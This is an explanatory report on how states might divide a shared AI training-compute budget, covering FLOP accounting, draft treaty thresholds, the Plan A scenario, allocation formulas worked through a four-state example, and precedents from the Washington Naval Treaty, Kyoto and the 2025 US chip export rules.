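# Dividing a Shared AI Compute Budget Among States: Quotas, Auctions and Credit for Contributions

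## What a shared compute budget is and what it would count

A shared compute budget is an agreed limit on how much computation a group of states may use to train advanced AI in a given period, with rules for dividing that total among them. "Compute" means both the computation that AI chips do and their capacity to do it. Each member state would hold a quota, an official record would list each state's use, and a state that supplied chips, power or money to a common project would receive credit for it. No states are publicly known to run such a scheme. Few published proposals go beyond a sketch, so much of the detail has to come from fields where states already share something scarce, such as emissions trading, treaty quotas and jointly owned infrastructure.

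The argument for a limit starts from the fear that the most powerful AI systems could do enormous harm and that no developer will hold back alone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. The argument about shares starts from the position of states that cannot train leading models. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) describes them as having to choose between depending on American or Chinese systems and being weak without them. Such a state has little reason to sign a limit that would keep it in that position. An agreement with wide membership would therefore have to define what it counts and then settle who may use how much.

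### Compute, FLOP and chips

Today's AI systems are neural networks, which are very large sets of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train a network by repeatedly passing data through it and correcting the weights until the outputs are good enough to use. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides a model's life into development and deployment. Development includes the main training, which takes the most computation, and then "enhancement", in which developers fine-tune the model or reward it for good answers. Most people in the field now call this second stage post-training. In deployment, many copies of the finished model answer requests, a use of compute called inference.

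The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The size of a training run, meaning the continuous use of many chips to produce or further train one model, is the total number of FLOP it consumes. There are two common ways to estimate it. One starts from the model:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. A model with 100 billion weights that reads 1.7 trillion tokens comes to about 10^24 FLOP. (Some designs use only part of the weights for each token, and then only the active part goes into the formula.) The other estimate starts from the hardware:

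training FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation, the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice, is well below one because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. The hardware estimate matters more for a treaty because buildings, chips and electricity leave traces that an outsider can look for, while developers keep weights and token counts secret.

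Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a common data-centre chip) with the same processing speed. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about twice that on 8-bit numbers. A limit in FLOP therefore has to specify the number format, or developers will gain room by switching to a shorter one. US export rules deal with this by using total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it works on.

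### Ten thousand permits and four states

Suppose that four states, A, B, C and D, agree on a budget of 10,000 permits a year. Each permit gives its holder the right to use 10^24 FLOP of training compute once, after which the keeper of the ledger cancels it. One H100 running for a year at 40% utilisation delivers

10^15 × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP

and 10^24 divided by that figure is about 79. A permit is thus worth roughly 80 H100s for a year, or 960 for a month. The whole budget is 10^28 FLOP, the work of some 800,000 H100s, and it will only bind if the four states between them have more than that available for training.

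| State | Share of existing AI chip capacity | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 5% |
| B | 15% | 20% |
| C | 10% | 15% |
| D | 5% | 60% |

Each column is a claim somebody would bring to the negotiation, not a quota. Dividing the permits by capacity would give A 7,000 and D 500, while dividing them by population would give A 500 and D 6,000.

The largest training run for which Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, had published an estimate by September 2025 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 500 permits, or 40,000 H100s running for a year. The budget would cover twenty such runs. A state with 500 permits could complete one, with nothing left for experiments, smaller models or a failed attempt.

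### Why proposals limit compute

Sastry and colleagues list the inputs to AI development as data, algorithms and compute, along with the skilled people who put them together. Data, algorithms and finished models are files, which anyone can copy at almost no cost without depriving another user, whereas chips are physical objects. They base their case on four properties that follow from or accompany chips being physical.

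Large-scale compute is detectable, because the biggest projects need thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a great deal of power. It is excludable, because whoever controls the chips can keep others from using them. It is quantifiable in a way that data quality and algorithmic ingenuity are not. Its supply chain is also concentrated, with a handful of firms dominating chip design, chip fabrication and the making of the lithography machines that print the circuits.

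The case is good, but the four properties do not support a budget equally well. Detectability and concentration help a government find and count chips. A training budget also requires knowing what the chips were used for, so the claim that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified" is too strong. A government can easily count the H100s in a data center, but establishing that they were used for training in March and for serving customers in April takes access that few owners would volunteer.

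Sastry and colleagues also acknowledge that some narrow models could be dangerous while using little compute, that hardware and algorithms keep improving, and that controls give people a reason to evade them. They advise against regulating small-scale computing at all. They list redistributing AI development between countries, changing the overall pace of progress and building a joint AI "megaproject" as possible uses of compute policy. A shared budget could combine all three, but the nineteen authors offer them as illustrations and say that they disagree about which would be desirable.

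### One run, the yearly total, or the chips

A treaty could cap the size of any single training run, the total training FLOP in a period, or the stock of chips and its growth rate. People often call all of these "compute caps", but they differ greatly.

A cap on the size of one run, here called a threshold, applies directly to the models that worry people most, but it does not limit how many runs a state conducts. A developer can also evade it by training a model to just under the threshold and later training the same model further under another name. A threshold therefore needs a rule that adds up all the compute used for one model, including post-training. A total budget is much harder to evade this way, because every FLOP counts the same whether it belongs to one large run or fifty small ones.

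A total budget without a threshold, by contrast, does not limit the size of any single run. State A could use all 7,000 of its permits on one run of 7 × 10^27 FLOP, fourteen times Epoch's largest estimate. If the danger comes from individual very capable models, that would be worse than fourteen runs of the present size. Anyone designing a budget for safety would therefore want a threshold as well.

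A limit on training does not cover inference, so a developer can often still get better results from a finished model by letting it work longer on each problem or by running many copies at once. The boundary between training and inference is also blurred. In reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, the model makes many attempts at a problem and a scoring program rewards the good ones. Making those attempts is the same operation as answering a user, and it can use a large part of the run's compute. If the rules count only the step that changes the weights, they miss much of the compute used in post-training. The sensible rule would count all compute that feeds into a change of weights against the budget, including the attempts, though this is our own conclusion and does not come from any treaty text.

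Some proposals treat inference separately. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose tradable limits on the computation used in deployment. The limits would apply to companies rather than states, and the aim is efficiency. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has instead suggested fixing a ratio between uses, which would still let total compute grow. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, his list of early steps includes a rule that 80% of compute go to serving customers and 20% to research and development.

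Capping chips is easier to check, and the US wrote such caps into its AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, which placed most countries in a middle tier and limited each one's chip imports. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) puts the limit at 790 million TPP per country between 2025 and 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s. Running all year at 40% utilisation, that many chips would use up 625 permits in the four-state example, a little more than one run of the largest size. But the cap did not govern how a country used its chips, and they would yield another 625 permits' worth of compute each following year. Weaker chips such as Nvidia's H20 did not count towards the cap. The cap was also not shared, since the exporting state imposed it on the importers. By July 2025, Egan (2025), at the Center for a New American Security, was describing the framework as rescinded.

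### What the draft treaties limit

The best-known treaty proposals use thresholds. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published a draft in 2023 whose main provision, which they called a "global compute cap", would ban developing any AI system with more than an agreed amount of compute. It would not limit the worldwide total. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposed a limit of 10^27 FLOP on training one model and a second limit, 10^20 FLOP per second, on the speed at which a model may run. The second limit is unusual because it applies directly to inference.

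Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set much lower limits. They would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the size of one permit in the example. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring by the authorities of a coalition led by the United States and China. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. They note that several recent models are just above the upper limit, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. They argue for such a low limit because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous and setting it too high could be an irreversible mistake. Aguirre's training limit is a thousand times higher, a sign of how little agreement there is on where danger begins.

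To make the thresholds enforceable, Scher and colleagues would also forbid anyone to gather more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. But sixteen H100s at 40% utilisation reach 10^22 FLOP in about eighteen days, so an owner could cross the lower threshold on unmonitored equipment. The same machines would take about five years to reach 10^24, so a cluster of that size seems unlikely to undermine the prohibition itself, at least with present algorithms.

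None of these thresholds divides compute among states. Suppose the four states adopt the 10^24 limit and own 800,000 H100s for training between them, in the proportions of the table. State A, with 560,000, can carry out 7,000 runs of the maximum size each year, while State D, with 40,000, can carry out 500. Both comply with the limit, but State A can do fourteen times as much training because it has fourteen times as many chips. Coalition officials who approve runs could in principle refuse some because a state had taken more than its share, but they would then be administering a quota.

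States that ban nearly all frontier training can mostly ignore the question of how to divide compute among themselves. If nobody may train a leading model, there are no leading models to ration, and the low limit itself removes most of the inequality between states. Dividing compute becomes a pressing problem when states let frontier training continue at a limited pace, because each permitted run is then valuable and not everyone can train at once.

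### Plan A and its cap on growth

The most elaborate recent proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, takes that middle course. Released in July 2026 by Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, it is a year-by-year story of how governments might handle AI well. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox report that the group gives Plan A or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening.

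According to hardlyworking1's unofficial *Executive summary*, countries first declare their computing infrastructure and pause all new training runs, probably by verifying that chips do inference only. Training resumes after long negotiations, under a regime in which companies publish their research. Scott Alexander, who contributed writing to the plan but speaks for himself, gives more detail in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two powers take joint control of the supply of new chips and move nearly all existing ones (the authors estimate 98.5%) into data centres that each side can audit. They then cap the capabilities of AI systems and raise the cap in step, at the same rate.

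Cap-and-trade enters at a later stage and limits hardware. An authority fixes a total, issues permits that add up to it and lets the holders trade them. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, quotes the central passage, in which the participating countries restrict AI-run industry to special economic zones and cap their robot and compute production at "'only' 4x annual growth". In 2032 the American cap stands at 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents. Permits become the scarce item, at around $200,000 for each robot. These permits cover machines and are not used up by training a model. If the Americans' 5 billion H100-equivalents did nothing but train, they would use more than 60 million of the example's permits in a year, over six thousand times the whole four-state budget. Plan A relies on the capability ceiling and research transparency to restrain training, and uses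 permits to restrain hardware growth.

The quoted passage gives a fourfold yearly increase, but Rodriguez and Cox write that nations cap growth at "one doubling per year via compute cap-and-trade". The difference matters because, over five years, doubling every year gives 32 times the starting amount and quadrupling gives 1,024 times. The most likely explanation is that the two figures measure different things. Rodriguez and Cox mention the doubling next to an estimate of about 85% annual GDP growth, which is close to a doubling of the economy, while the fourfold figure refers to the production of robots and chips. The scenario's own wording is the better guide for designing a compute limit.

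How the permits would be split between countries is much less clear than how many there would be. The review that quotes the American figure for 2032 treats the basis for such figures as an unsolved problem. It predicts that the robot cap will be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate and finds no obvious point on which China and the United States would converge, because a per-person rule would cut into China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to a rule based on how many robots each side already has. The interests are reversed for chips, because the United States has the larger stock and would gain from a rule based on existing holdings but lose from one based on population. A negotiation that covered both robots and chips might allow a trade between the two countries.

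Other passages point towards bargaining. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes the scenario as saying that governments forbid a training practice when a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider it unsafe. In a reply to the essay, *AI 2040*, someone writing as one of the plan's authors calls the proposed governance "relatively structureless", says that nations would have to muddle through case by case, and invites anyone with a better structure to propose it. That lack of structure is defensible in a scenario. In Alexander's telling, smaller countries join late as near-observers, follow the rules, and receive data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth. Buteau's *AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan Not a Forecast* describes governments auctioning permits and paying the proceeds to their own citizens as a dividend.

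If a cap lets every state's stock of chips grow by the same multiple each year, every state's share stays where it was when the agreement was signed. In ten years, State A would still hold 70% of a much larger total and State D 5%. An equal growth rate therefore allocates compute by existing capacity. Unequal growth rates have their own dangers. In Alexander's example, which uses economies instead of chips, a power growing by 150% a year would after a decade be nine times larger than a rival growing by 100%.

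### Why a fixed budget loosens

A FLOP limit caps an input, and developers keep getting more from that input. Better network designs, training methods and data reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. Scher and colleagues expect that by the time their agreement took effect, models trained at the 10^24 FLOP limit could be much more capable than models trained with the same compute today.

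Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the speed in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). From models published between 2012 and 2023 they found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The data stop before the recent growth of post-training, so the figure can only illustrate the size of the effect. With a halving every eight months, the multiplier after t years is

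2^(12t/8)

which gives 2.8 after one year and about 23 after three. The 10,000 permits of year three would then do what 226,000 permits do at the start. At the slow end of the range the three-year multiplier is about 6, and at the fast end nearly 150. Negotiators would be fixing a number whose meaning in three years' time they could not predict to within a factor of twenty.

The drift changes the distribution as well as the total. A model that required 500 permits at the outset would require about 22 three years later, so State D, whose 500 permits once covered one such model, could train more than twenty. This is welcome if the budget is meant to let poorer members catch up, but if it is meant to keep a certain level of capability out of reach, it fails even with every member in full compliance. The exemption for small clusters would also allow more capable models. Sixteen H100s do about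 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, and after three years of progress at the central rate that would match a run of 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP today, slightly more than DeepSeek-R1 took.

The proposals answer this in opposite ways. Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better algorithms, which addresses the cause but means policing what scientists may study. Plan A would have all such research published, so progress would continue but everyone would see it coming. A third option, which follows from the arithmetic and not from either proposal, is to shrink the budget on a schedule. To hold its effect constant at the central rate, the four states would have to cut the number of permits by about 65% every year. By year three they would have 442 left between them, fewer than one run of the largest size needs at the start. State A seems unlikely to agree in advance to go from several thousand permits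 to a few hundred based on an estimate with so wide a range. A periodic review with technical advice seems more realistic, though each review would reopen the bargain.

The budget itself might slow the improvement a little, because researchers test new methods by training models, and those experiments would use permits like any other run. The size of this effect is unknown.

### Who holds the compute, and where governments stand

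The capacity column in the example is about as lopsided as the real distribution of compute. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* states that the United States controls approximately 75% of AI compute, and the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, writes that roughly 75% of the world's AI compute is deployed in the United States. Although the figures match, they measure different things, because American companies own data centres abroad and foreign companies rent capacity in America. Epoch AI's 2025 data on large chip clusters put China's share at about 15%, but the sample covered only a minority of the world's clusters.

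The Institute for Progress expects the American share to hold, given the clusters now under construction, but there is some evidence that it could change. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) ranks countries as sites for data centres and finds that speed of construction matters more than any other factor, including the price of electricity. The United States and the United Arab Emirates rank highest. A one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. A treaty that fixed quotas by capacity on a particular date would reward whoever had built fastest before it, so governments that expected the treaty would have a strong reason to build quickly.

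Governments' recent joint statements on AI have mostly concerned its adoption and benefits. The US Department of Commerce's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), a G20 text of September 2026, favours "sector-specific, risk-based approaches to AI deployment", which differ from a general limit on training. At the AI Impact Summit, 86 countries signed a statement that, Dawn reported, listed voluntary initiatives and made no concrete commitments to regulate.

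Governments are forming separate groups on AI. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reports that 35 countries signed a declaration on AI opportunity in June 2026 under Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supplies that AI depends on. Shortly before the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, 29 other countries, including Russia and Brazil, agreed to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Neither arrangement is a compute agreement, and a budget confined to one group would leave out much of the world's training. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI. On the figures above, they have about nine-tenths of the compute that a budget would have to cover.

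## Dividing the budget by formula or negotiation

Published proposals leave almost entirely open how much of a shared total each country should get. If the four states give permits away instead of selling them, every method of doing so comes down to a share:

Q_i = T × s_i

Each state i receives a quota Q_i equal to its share s_i of the total budget T, which is 10,000 permits a year in the example. The shares add up to one, so a larger share for one state leaves less for the others. Governments usually prefer the formula that gives them the most, but they tend to defend it as a matter of principle.

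### Past use

The simplest rule gives each state a proportion of what it already uses, which emissions regulators call grandfathering. Bornstein and Bedi, writing about companies, give the formula as

A = γ × H

where A is the allowance, H is use in a baseline period and γ is a factor below one. Suppose that in the baseline year the four states did 12,500 permits' worth of training, the work of a million H100s, in proportion to their chip capacity. To fit that into 10,000 permits, γ has to be 0.8. State A used 8,750 and gets 7,000, while B gets 1,500, C gets 1,000 and D gets 500.

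The case for the rule is that every state takes the same proportional cut and none has to switch off more than a fifth of its training capacity. The rule also gives State A a reason to sign, and an agreement without A would cover less than a third of the chips.

However, a government that knows in advance which year will set the baseline can raise its use in that year. Suppose that State D learns this a year ahead. It buys another 50,000 H100s for $1.5 billion, at the $30,000 apiece that Bornstein and Bedi quote, and doubles its use from 625 to 1,250. Its share rises from 5% to 9.5% and its quota from 500 permits to about 950, every year for as long as the baseline stands. The extra runs need not produce anything useful. If all four states double their use, their shares stay the same, but they own twice as many chips. The rule also discourages restraint, because a state that had slowed its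 training out of caution would get a smaller quota than one that had not.

### Output

Emissions regulators have partly answered these complaints with benchmarking, which Bornstein and Bedi describe as the most common way of giving allowances away. The formula is

A = O × B × C

O is a company's output, such as tons of steel, and B is a benchmark for how much pollution each ton should produce. Some regulators set B at 90% of the average, and others set it at the level of the best tenth of producers. C is an "assistance factor", normally 1. Regulators can raise it to stop a firm moving abroad or lower it to penalise the firm. An efficient company gets more allowances than it needs, and an inefficient one gets too few.

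Bornstein and Bedi's scheme measures a company's output in FLOP, sets the benchmark as the power needed per FLOP, and issues allowances in units of power. This cannot work for a budget that already counts FLOP, because every state would get what it used. The states would need another measure of output, such as the number of models finished to an agreed standard, though this is an extrapolation and not anybody's proposal. Suppose developers finished 13 such models in A, four in B, two in C and one in D. B's developers used the least compute per model, about 470 permits' worth, compared with 670 in A. With a benchmark of 500 permits per model, A gets 6,500, B 2,000, C 1,000 and D 500.

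But the benchmark has no effect here. Had the states chosen 400, the quotas would have totaled 8,000, and scaling them up by a quarter to use the whole budget would have produced the same numbers. With a fixed total and one kind of product, B cancels out and the budget is divided in proportion to each state's number of models. This rewards states for producing as many models as possible, which is a strange incentive in an agreement meant to slow the training of powerful AI. The assistance factor does not cancel out, because it can differ between states, so the states would resume bargaining over it.

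### People, states, wealth and need

A population rule sets s_i at the state's share of the members' combined population, which gives State D 6,000 permits and State A 500. Supporters of the rule can argue that everyone bears the risks of advanced AI, and that being born near a data centre doesn't entitle anyone to more of the benefits. The rule is also very hard to manipulate, since no government can change its population quickly.

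In practice, D has enough chips to use only 625 permits a year, and A would have to leave 94% of its training capacity idle. If no state may sell permits or rent foreign chips, the four together would use only 4,250 of their 10,000 permits in the first year. A government that mainly wants less training might welcome this, but D would get little from its large quota unless it could sell the surplus.

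Equal shares, s_i = 1/n, give each of the four states 2,500. The rule needs no data, and the argument for it is that states are legally equal. It is the best rule here for C, and it ties with division by GDP as the best for B. A bloc gets more if it counts as several states instead of one, so the states sharing the budget would have to decide whether the European Union counts as one party or 27.

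If A, B, C and D produce 45%, 25%, 20% and 10% of the group's combined GDP, dividing the budget by GDP gives them 4,500, 2,500, 2,000 and 1,000 permits. GDP roughly tracks a country's ability to build and use data centres, and statistical offices already publish it. The rule hardly changes governments' behaviour, because they already want a larger GDP. They would still argue over how to measure it. India's share of world output, for example, more than doubles if economists adjust for local prices instead of converting at market exchange rates.

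"Need" has no agreed formula. One possibility weights each state's population by how poor it is:

s_i ∝ population × (average GDP per head ÷ the state's own GDP per head)

On the figures above, this gives D 9,283 permits and A 14, and it would reward any government that could make its economy look smaller. A floor is a milder way to recognise need. Each state could first receive 500 permits, enough for one run of the largest size, and the other 8,000 could be divided in proportion to past use. Compared with pure grandfathering, A would receive 900 fewer permits and D would receive 900 instead of 500. A floor makes sense for compute because a quota too small for one serious training run is worth much less per permit than one that is just large enough.

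### What the choice of formula is worth

States can also mix the rules. With weight w on past use and the rest on population,

Q_i = T × [w × share of past use + (1 − w) × share of population]

An equal mix, w = 0.5, gives A 3,750 permits, B 1,750, C 1,250 and D 3,250.

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past use | 7,000 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Output (models finished) | 6,500 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
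| Floor of 500, rest by past use | 6,100 | 1,700 | 1,300 | 900 |
| GDP | 4,500 | 2,500 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Half past use, half population | 3,750 | 1,750 | 1,250 | 3,250 |
| Equal shares | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Population | 500 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 6,000 |
| Need (population weighted by poverty) | 14 | 413 | 290 | 9,283 |

A's quota differs by 6,500 permits, enough for thirteen runs of the largest size, depending on whether it is based on past use or population. Most later design choices affect far fewer permits. If the states set aside a tenth of the budget for auction or to reward contributions, all four would be competing for just 1,000 permits. If inspectors misjudged A's use by 10%, the error would be at most 700 permits. In the mixed formula, each percentage point of weight changes A's quota by 65 permits a year, so eight points cover a run of the largest size. Only changing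 the total budget or selling most of it would matter as much as the choice between past use and population.

B and C would each gain only 500 permits from switching to the population rule, so they have much less at stake. The dispute is mainly between A and D, and B and C might trade their support for something else, such as a floor or data centres on their territory.

### Ratios fixed at Washington

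Governments can also skip the formula and bargain over the shares directly. The best-known precedent is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the total tonnage of each country's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The United States and the British Empire each got 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, a ratio of about 5:5:3:1.67:1.67. The treaty combined these national quotas with a threshold, limiting any single capital ship to 35,000 tons.

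The ratio came from a plan that Charles Evans Hughes, the American Secretary of State, presented at the opening of the conference. The plan grandfathered existing fleets, setting shares in round numbers that roughly followed their strength, including partly built ships. Japan wanted 70% of the American tonnage but settled for 60%, as part of a deal in which the three Pacific powers promised not to add fortifications on many of their islands. American codebreakers had been reading the Japanese government's instructions to its delegates and knew that Japan would accept the lower figure.

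Japan also refused to scrap the *Mutsu*, a battleship it had only just finished and Hughes had counted as incomplete. To restore the balance, the Americans completed two more battleships and the British built two new ones. One ship finished in time therefore raised the tonnage that three navies kept, and a data centre finished just before a baseline date could similarly raise several states' compute quotas.

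A state negotiating its share of compute may accept a smaller one in return for something outside the quota, as Japan did with the fortifications. Competition would probably move to whatever the quota leaves out. The treaty capped the size of each cruiser but not total cruiser tonnage, and the navies spent the 1920s building cruisers of the maximum size. A bargained ratio also lacks a rule for updating it. Japanese naval officers came to resent the 60% ratio as a mark of inferiority, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

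### Kyoto and the stale baseline

The Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty that governments adopted in 1997, combined past use with bargaining. Each industrialised country received an "assigned amount" of greenhouse gas emissions for the years 2008 to 2012:

assigned amount = 5 × base-year emissions × agreed percentage

The Kyoto Protocol limited each developed country's emissions to a percentage of their level in a base year, which was 1990 for most countries. The percentage was 92 for the European Union, 93 for the United States, 94 for Japan, 100 for Russia and Ukraine, 108 for Australia and 110 for Iceland. No formula produced these numbers. The Union's 15 members at the time divided their joint target among themselves, with help from a sector-by-sector calculation by researchers at Utrecht. Germany took on a cut of 21%, while Portugal could increase its emissions by 27%.

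Countries even negotiated the base year. Several formerly communist countries chose years in the late 1980s, before their industrial output fell. Australia secured a clause that let it count emissions from clearing land in its 1990 figure, which raised its baseline just as land clearing was declining. A compute agreement would leave similar room for negotiation, because someone has to decide whether H includes failed runs, experiments and post-training.

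Russia and Ukraine benefited most from the choice of 1990 as the baseline year. Their heavy industry collapsed after 1990, and by the time of the Kyoto conference their emissions were already far below the baseline. Russia's assigned amount was about 16.6 billion tonnes, and it ended the period with 5 to 6 billion unused. Ukraine had about 4.6 billion and used less than half. Critics called the surplus "hot air" because it did not come from any effort to cut emissions. Together the two surpluses were more than four times the total reduction the European Union had promised, and other governments could buy them instead of cutting their own emissions.

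Negotiators of a compute treaty would need a baseline year that ended before anyone expected an agreement, so that states could not inflate their baselines. But an older year resembles the present less, and chip stocks change much faster than national emissions. Suppose State B has tripled its chips since the baseline year while the other states have doubled theirs. B now owns 21% of the chips but gets 15% of the permits, and it will see the baseline as a way to hold it back. Averaging over several years would reduce the problem but not remove it. Officials could reconstruct past capacity more reliably than past training because chip sales leave invoices.

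### The American chip caps of 2025

The closest real example of national compute quotas is the AI Diffusion Rule, a US export rule written by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department. The previous section gave the rule's headline limit, but the full text, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), contains a more elaborate allocation system.

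The rule sorted the world into three groups. Eighteen allies and partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could buy advanced chips almost without restriction. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, faced a presumption of denial, as did Macau. The rule applied the equal-shares formula to every other country, so India got the same default allocation as Malta despite their difference in size.

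Buyers had several ways around the default (an H100 has a TPP of about 15,800):

| Route | Limit in TPP | H100-equivalents | Permits a year if used only for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 21 |
| Default for a whole country, to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | 625 |
| Country whose government gave security assurances | up to 1,580 million | 100,000 | 1,250 |
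| One approved company in one country, by 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 | 4,000 |

Small orders did not count against the national cap, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government could double its country's allocation by aligning its export controls and technology security with those of the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), the official list of countries that had done so, was still empty in late January 2025.

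The largest increases came through companies. A data centre owner that met strict security conditions could apply to become a "National Validated End User" with its own allocation, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* confirms was separate from the country's. Several such companies could operate in the same country. Approved companies from the United States and the exempt allies could also build abroad, but could place at most 7% of their AI computing power in any one country outside the exempt group and at most 25% in all such countries combined. American companies had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

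The national cap was therefore much looser than it looked, because a single approved company could hold more than six times its country's default allocation. The company allocations were also capped, at levels that rose on a fixed schedule rather than depending on population or past use. The Bureau said these levels represented clusters about 12 months, or one generation, behind what it thought the most advanced models would need.

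Within each country, officials would have counted licences against the default allocation in the order they approved them, and refused further applications once the cap was reached. Applicants had to show an actual purchase order, and licences generally lasted a year, which made it harder to reserve a share without using it. Chips that broke or left the country no longer counted. The Bureau described the 790 million as a limit on the cumulative stock to the end of 2027, though one sentence refers to officials adding up licences "in a given calendar year", which is a looser test. An international ledger would need to avoid this ambiguity.

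None of this was ever applied. On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, the Bureau told its officials not to enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The rule remained in the regulations for another eighteen months, and exporters were unsure what still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance from May 2026 confirming that the older controls on Chinese-owned companies remained in force. In November 2026, a rule mainly about remote access to chips formally abolished the country tiers, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The new rule states that the old one "has never been enforced", as quoted in The Vanguard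 USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

The case is therefore good evidence of how officials would write a national compute quota and how the capped countries react to one, but it provides no evidence on whether such a quota would work.

### The draft tiers of March 2026

The Trump administration considered a replacement that dropped the country caps. A draft that Reuters saw in March 2026 gave allies no general exemption. The Indian Express' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports* reports that the conditions became stricter as the number of chips rose. Even installations of fewer than 1,000 chips could need a licence, unless the exporter monitored them and the buyer ran software that stopped the chips from being linked into a cluster. Foreign companies that wanted up to 100,000 would need assurances from their government. Installations of up to 200,000 could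 involve visits by American officials. For 200,000 or more, Washington was considering requiring security guarantees or investment in American data centres.

Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* reports that the top tier applied to a single organisation's chips in one country and was counted in Nvidia GB300s, each more than twice as fast as an H100. The tiers were thus thresholds for individual projects, not national quotas, since a country could have had any number of projects. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had reportedly already agreed to match each dollar spent on AI infrastructure at home with a dollar in the United States. On those terms, a state's access to compute depends on what it can pay and negotiate.

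The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on 13 March. An American official insisted that it "was always a draft and remains a draft", according to CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*, and a former official blamed disagreements within the administration. Within fourteen months, one government had written an equal cap, refused to enforce it, and drafted and dropped a system of case-by-case bargaining. Four governments that had to agree with each other would be unlikely to settle on a method more easily.

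### Who has the better claim

State A's best argument begins with its companies, which took the financial risk of buying chips when nobody knew whether they would pay off. A population rule would leave nearly all of that training capacity idle for the benefit of states that could not yet use the permits. State A can also argue that keeping frontier training in a few places is safer. The Bureau of Industry and Security held that exports of advanced models, or of the means to make them, increase the risk of theft or diversion even when the buyer is trustworthy and in an allied country. The worry had some basis. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said that Malaysia had been adding around three gigawatts of data centre capacity within a few years, much of it for Chinese companies. Countries can also benefit from a model without training it. The American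 rule placed no new restrictions on using advanced models over the internet, and State A could offer the other three states guaranteed access to its own.

State D can answer that past use mostly reflects which states got rich first. It may also reflect which states were allowed to buy chips, and a state left short by another state's export controls would then be held to a low quota permanently. A state that relies on somebody else's model can use it only as long as the owner allows. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reports that Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the US Senate that the Diffusion Rule had sent a message to 120 nations that they "couldn't necessarily count on us" for AI. Microsoft sells AI abroad and so had an interest in saying this, but D has the same fear. Permits would also be valuable property, so giving 70%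 of them to the state with 5% of the people would transfer wealth to those who already have the most.

D can also argue that A's past use of compute is a reason to give it a smaller share. A still has the models it trained before the agreement, so it would start years ahead even if quotas were equal from now on. Brazil made a similar argument in climate negotiations in 1997, when it proposed dividing emission cuts among industrialised countries according to how much each had contributed to warming.

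The objections to the American rule also suggest that states care about their rank as much as the amount of compute they can get. The rule exempted ten members of the European Union but not the other seventeen. The European Commission complained that the rule would reduce dozens of countries to "second-tier status", and its spokesman argued that the Union was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. States may find a single formula that applies to all of them easier to accept than a tier, even if the formula gives them less compute.

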